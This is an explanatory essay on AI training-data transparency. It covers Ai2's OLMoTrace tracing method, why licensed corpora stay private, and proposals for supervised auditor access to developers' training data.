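Most people can't search trillions of tokens themselves, so in April 2025 Ai2 released OLMoTrace, a tool that links parts of a model's answer to matching text in its training data. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the tool searches about 4.6 trillion tokens, usually within seconds.

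One of Ai2's examples is a story that the model wrote in the style of J. R. R. Tolkien, which contains the words "I'm going on an adventure". OLMoTrace traces the phrase in these steps:

1. It finds every run of words in the story that also appears, word for word, in the training text. If a shorter match lies inside a longer one, it keeps only the longer one.
2. It keeps the least common matches, up to about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. To estimate how common a match is, it multiplies the frequencies of its tokens. Four tokens that each make up one in 50 of the corpus give about 1.6 in ten million, while five that each make up one in a thousand give one in a thousand trillion, so the tool prefers the second.
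3. It retrieves up to ten training documents that contain each remaining match.
4. It ranks these documents by how closely they resemble the whole conversation, then highlights the matches for the user.

One document it found for the adventure phrase was fan fiction about *The Hobbit*. Bilbo Baggins shouts the line in the 2012 film, so film dialogue had entered the corpus through a fan's story. With a closed model, someone who noticed the phrase might have assumed that the developer had trained on the script.

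The match doesn't prove that the model learned the phrase from that story. Other documents may contain it, and a model could also put five ordinary words together by itself. OLMoTrace misses facts that the model learned but states in new words, as people usually want an assistant to do. To test whether one source mattered, a researcher would still have to retrain the model without it. Anyone with enough computing power can do that, since Ai2 publishes the corpus and the code.

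### Why licensed text stays private

An owner that sells access to an archive can't let the buyer publish it, because other developers could then use it for free. Ai2 can publish its corpora because they consist largely of text that was already on the open web, though Ai2 doesn't own the copyright in most of that text and some copyright holders object to such use. The Common Pile avoids much of this problem because its text is openly licensed, but it contains very little journalism.

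Publishing a corpus also makes it easier for owners to find their work and complain. Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used, disappeared from its main host in 2023 after a Danish anti-piracy group demanded its removal, but the models trained on it remained available. Developers who keep their corpora secret face less of this pressure.

FlexOlmo lets the owner of an archive train a module on it and contribute that module to an open model without publishing the archive. But outsiders can't search the archive, so the finished model is only partly open to inspection. The owner could allow limited access, such as through a version of OLMoTrace that showed the title and date of a matching article and perhaps one sentence. The tool would have to prevent users from reconstructing whole articles through thousands of searches.

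### The case for secrecy and supervised access

Developers' best argument for secrecy is that choosing and mixing data takes skill and money, and a competitor that saw exactly how they did it could copy them. The Commission accepted this argument when it decided not to ask for the exact mixture. Even the names of suppliers can reveal a developer's plans. Competitors who learn that a developer has just licensed thousands of hours of surgical video can guess what its next model will do.

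Keeping information from competitors is a weaker reason to hide licences that are already public. OpenAI has announced its partnership with News Corp, so competitors would learn little if it confirmed that a model was trained on News Corp's archive. A short public entry for each licence could list the owner, the end date, whether the licence covers training or retrieval, and whether it is exclusive. The price could stay private. Some owners would object, since a publisher that licenses its archive secretly may not want its journalists to ask for a share of the money or other developers to learn how it negotiates.

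Privacy is a better reason not to publish a whole corpus. In its California statement, OpenAI acknowledges that its training data may include personal information, and people who let a company train on their conversations haven't agreed to let strangers read them. But privacy doesn't justify keeping out an auditor who works under confidentiality rules, and it didn't stop the New York Times's lawyers from inspecting OpenAI's training data.

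Burnat and Davidson recommend secure research environments for platform data, and the same method could work for training corpora. Researchers submit a program, the program runs where the data is stored, and someone checks the results before they are released. The US Census Bureau already supports hundreds of projects a year this way, at 37 secure locations. Burnat and Davidson roughly estimate that the infrastructure for such a system would cost $2–5 million, a small sum for a leading AI company.

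An auditor with access to two developers' corpora could measure how much they overlap, which no public document shows. Suppose one developer has licensed 40 million articles and another has licensed 30 million, and 20 million articles appear in both corpora. Together they have 50 million different articles and share 40% of them. The auditor could publish that percentage without naming an owner or quoting a sentence. The auditor would still have to test the models to find out how much the difference between the corpora affects what the models know.

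Supervised access can also fail because a developer that chooses its auditor, or can veto the report, may allow only flattering results. McGrady and colleagues avoid YouTube's official research access partly because they don't want to seek Google's approval for each project. An audit would be more credible if a regulator chose the auditor and the developer could remove confidential details but not conclusions. The auditor would also need the complete corpus, including data that the developer had filtered out or deleted after training, because an auditor can't tell from the files a company provides whether something is missing.
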